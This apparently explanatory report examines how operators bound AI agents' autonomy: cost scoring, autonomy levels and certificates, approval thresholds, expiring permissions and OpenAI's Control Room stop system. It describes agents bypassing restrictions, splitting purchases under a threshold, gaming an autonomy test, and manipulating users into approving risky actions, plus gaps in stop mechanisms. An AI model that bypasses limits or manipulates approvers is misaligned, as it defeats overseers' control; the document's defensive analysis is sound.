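Suppose a company wants to change its sales software, and the change is worth $400. A failure after release would cost $1,000. The company counts an hour of review as $100 and sets the other two weights to 1. For simplicity, all three plans deliver the full $400.

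| Plan | Model and tests | Review | Expected loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model, long review | $3 | 3 hours, $300 | 5% × $1,000 = $50 | $47 |
| Strong model, thorough tests, short review | $30 | 1 hour, $100 | 3% × $1,000 = $30 | $240 |
| Strong model, thorough tests, no review | $30 | None | 15% × $1,000 = $150 | $220 |

The first plan comes last because someone has to spend three hours checking weak code. Its model bill is by far the smallest, so an operator who looked only at that bill would choose it.

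### Weights, estimates and firm rules

The second plan beats the third by only $20. If the company valued an hour of review at $125, the second plan would score $215 and the unreviewed plan would win. Bhati leaves the weights to each organisation, which is reasonable because a bank and a games studio can tolerate different risks. But a manager who wants less review can get it by changing one weight, and the decision will still appear to be based on a calculation.

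A fixed weight on attention also doesn't keep the total within what reviewers can do, so the company needs a cap as well. If it has 40 such tasks a week and only 20 hours of review, it can't use the second plan for all of them. In this example an hour of review prevents $120 of expected loss, so the company should use the hour elsewhere if it would prevent more there.

Expected losses are hard to estimate. The unreviewed plan would be the better choice if its chance of failure were below 13% instead of 15%, but estimating a rate near 13% to within 2 percentage points takes data from about 1,100 similar unreviewed changes. Rare disasters are even harder to estimate. A 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 million adds $100 to the expected loss, the cost of an hour of review, but a few hundred past tasks would provide almost no information about that risk.

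A weighted sum can also favor a plan that breaks what should be a firm rule. Suppose a fourth plan tests the software on real customer records, which company policy forbids agents to read. It costs $20, needs 15 minutes of review and has an expected loss of $50, so it scores $305 and beats the others. Bhati proposes keeping mandatory security and policy constraints outside the sum, so that the company rejects the fourth plan before scoring it. Foster similarly proposes a "safety envelope" of states that an agent must stay within whatever its goal.

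This answer works for dangers covered by a written rule. Any other danger is accounted for only in the estimate of expected loss, which may be poor.

Bhati's paper reviews other people's research and reports no experiments. It presents the autonomy budget as a hypothesis. Bhati also recommends a simpler policy of setting autonomy by type of change, giving agents more freedom with documentation than with payments or security. That may achieve much of the benefit without the budget arithmetic.

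### Five levels and a certificate

Scales of automation are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely controlling undersea equipment, and also mentions the levels of driving automation. For AI agents, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes scales based on the agent's performance, the agent's role and the user's role.

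Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request | Plan and direct the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edit the plan or take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Give feedback, pause the agent or request changes |
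| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it gets stuck or needs consent | Approve, reject or supply a password |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Read the logs or use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues describe how an agent would handle the same request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy, at all five levels of autonomy. At level 3 the agent asks which research to read closely. At level 4 it chooses a format for the report and asks only for confirmation. At level 5 it delivers the finished report.

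Feng and colleagues regard autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so the model and tools stay the same throughout. A very capable agent may still have to consult its user before every action, while one that can only use a calculator may run all day unsupervised.

Autonomy levels describe how a person takes part but don't set how much an agent may do between approvals, so the operator still needs budgets for money and risk. One level-4 agent might need approval for purchases over $10, and another only for purchases over $10,000. Feng and colleagues also point out that a level-4 agent that needs one simple approval to start earning money may be about as risky as a level-5 agent that needs none.

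Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A developer would send a working agent to an outside body, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a company, with evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The body would run its own tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, in which case the developer would have to renew it.

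One proposed way to measure an agent's autonomy level is to run it on test tasks without help, then add approvals, then advice, and so on until it succeeds often enough. The more help it needs, the lower its level. This works for an agent that waits for an answer. But an agent that asks for advice and carries on if nobody replies could pass the round without help and count as level 5, even if its designers meant people to guide it.

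The certificate is an untested proposal. It would help other developers know what to expect of an agent, but it can't block an action, so something else still has to enforce the level. Frequent changes to prompts and tools could also make renewal a burden, although Feng and colleagues would allow a quicker procedure for minor updates.

### How much autonomy people give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them in Claude Code. A turn here lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts.

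The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models are probably not the whole explanation. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it larger tasks.

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs commands or changes files. New users turned on automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift, as users gain experience, from checking each action beforehand to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

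That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study averaged at least about five sessions a day. These heavy users may have been unusually willing to trust the agent from the start.

The agent also limits its own autonomy. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice of approaches (35%). People most often interrupted it to supply missing information or corrections (32%), and in 17% of cases they interrupted because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

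In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 73% is probably too high. Anthropic also couldn't tell from the sample whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later, or whether an action was real or part of a test.

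All the data come from one provider and predate the models of late 2026. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can test the results. More importantly, the data cover how people supervised agents but not how many harmful actions those people caught or missed, so they can't show how much autonomy is safe.

### When an agent should ask

Under an approval threshold, an agent can take small actions on its own, but a person must approve larger ones. The threshold may be an amount of money or a type of action, such as anything irreversible.

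If an agent takes 200 actions a day and each approval takes 15 seconds, a person would spend 50 minutes a day approving them all. If 0.8% of the actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, requiring approval only for those would produce one or two requests a day.

Asking is worthwhile when

chance of a mistake × loss × chance that the person catches it > cost of interrupting

If 1% of actions are mistakes, a person catches 80% of them and each interruption costs $2, the agent should ask for approval only when a mistake would cost more than $250. If the person is tired and catches only 20%, the threshold rises to $1,000. Requests are therefore less useful when people approve them carelessly, and asking more often may make people more careless.

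Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention. Users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful user would also accept nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. A better test would mix known bad requests in with the real ones and count how many of the bad ones people approved.

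Anthropic argues that requiring approval of every action would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. The company sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and its data don't compare the mistakes caught under each kind of supervision. The arithmetic is still a good reason to request approval only for actions that could do serious damage.

A spending threshold should apply to the running total as well as to each purchase, because an agent could otherwise make ten purchases of $90 under a $100 threshold. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential, so a program outside the agent should check actions against fixed categories, such as payments, deletions and messages to customers. The program will still miss harmful actions that fit none of these categories.

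### Permissions that expire and orders to stop

A time-limited permission ends without anyone having to remember to revoke it. Suppose an agent is moving a website to a new server, and the operator allows it to change the site's files for two hours. If the agent finishes in one hour, the permission expires an hour later. If the permission were permanent, the agent could later change the files by mistake, or an attacker who took over the agent could change them.

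The operator has to guess how long the job will take. If the permission expires too soon, the agent may stop with half the files moved, and if it lasts too long, it gives little protection. The agent can ask for an extension before time runs out, but this takes a person's attention. The system should check the expiry time before every action, and a sub-agent's permission should end no later than its parent's. Telescript's lifetime limit did not include this rule for sub-agents.

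Expiry is too slow for an agent that is already doing harm, so an operator also needs a way to stop it at once. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs in which the company's research models run. It halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps:

1. A monitoring system finds a possible problem and sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
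2. When the job next requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job may continue.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The delay comes from a cache in the permission check, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. In 35 seconds, the accounting agent with the $50,000 bill could have spent nearly $500 more. The 35 seconds also start only after a person or a monitoring program decides to stop the job, and an agent that nobody is watching can do much more damage before then. Refusing further model output also doesn't recall an email or a payment that the agent has already sent.

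If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request from the jobs it covers until Control Room is working again. A fault can therefore halt a lot of research, but if the jobs could continue during a fault, OpenAI would be unable to stop a dangerous one. 凤凰网 reports that the system covers all of OpenAI's research jobs with its most advanced models. The company has separate arrangements for the models it offers to customers.

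### Keeping the limit out of the agent's reach

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that agents had bypassed restrictions. Designers must therefore ensure that an agent cannot alter its own limit.

The agent shouldn't be able to change the limit in its settings, edit the record of what it has used, switch off the program that refuses its requests, or use the credentials of someone who can raise the limit. It may ask for more, but granting the request should require something it doesn't have, such as a person's fingerprint. The small, trusted mechanism that Foster recommends can enforce all this, as long as every route to a restricted action goes through it.

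Approval limits also depend on the person who approves requests. Feng and colleagues suggest that an agent with harmful aims might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. An approval screen should therefore show the action itself, such as the payee and the amount, and not only the agent's description of it.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft published in September 2026, includes a rule that a model should fail a task rather than break its limits. The 37-page draft is meant to guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it in an interview as a constitution of sorts (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*).

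The rule delays useful work when the limit is a mistake. If an administrator forgets to give an agent access to a folder it needs, the agent should stop, even if it could finish the job another way. If the agent reports what blocked it, the administrator can correct the permission and restart the task with little delay, but the delay is longer if the agent stops at midnight and nobody reads the report until morning.

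A model that follows the rule would save the operator from paying for repeated attempts to get around a restriction. But training did not make Lamb and colleagues' agents keep to every budget, and it may not make a model follow this rule every time, so the operator still needs an outside check.
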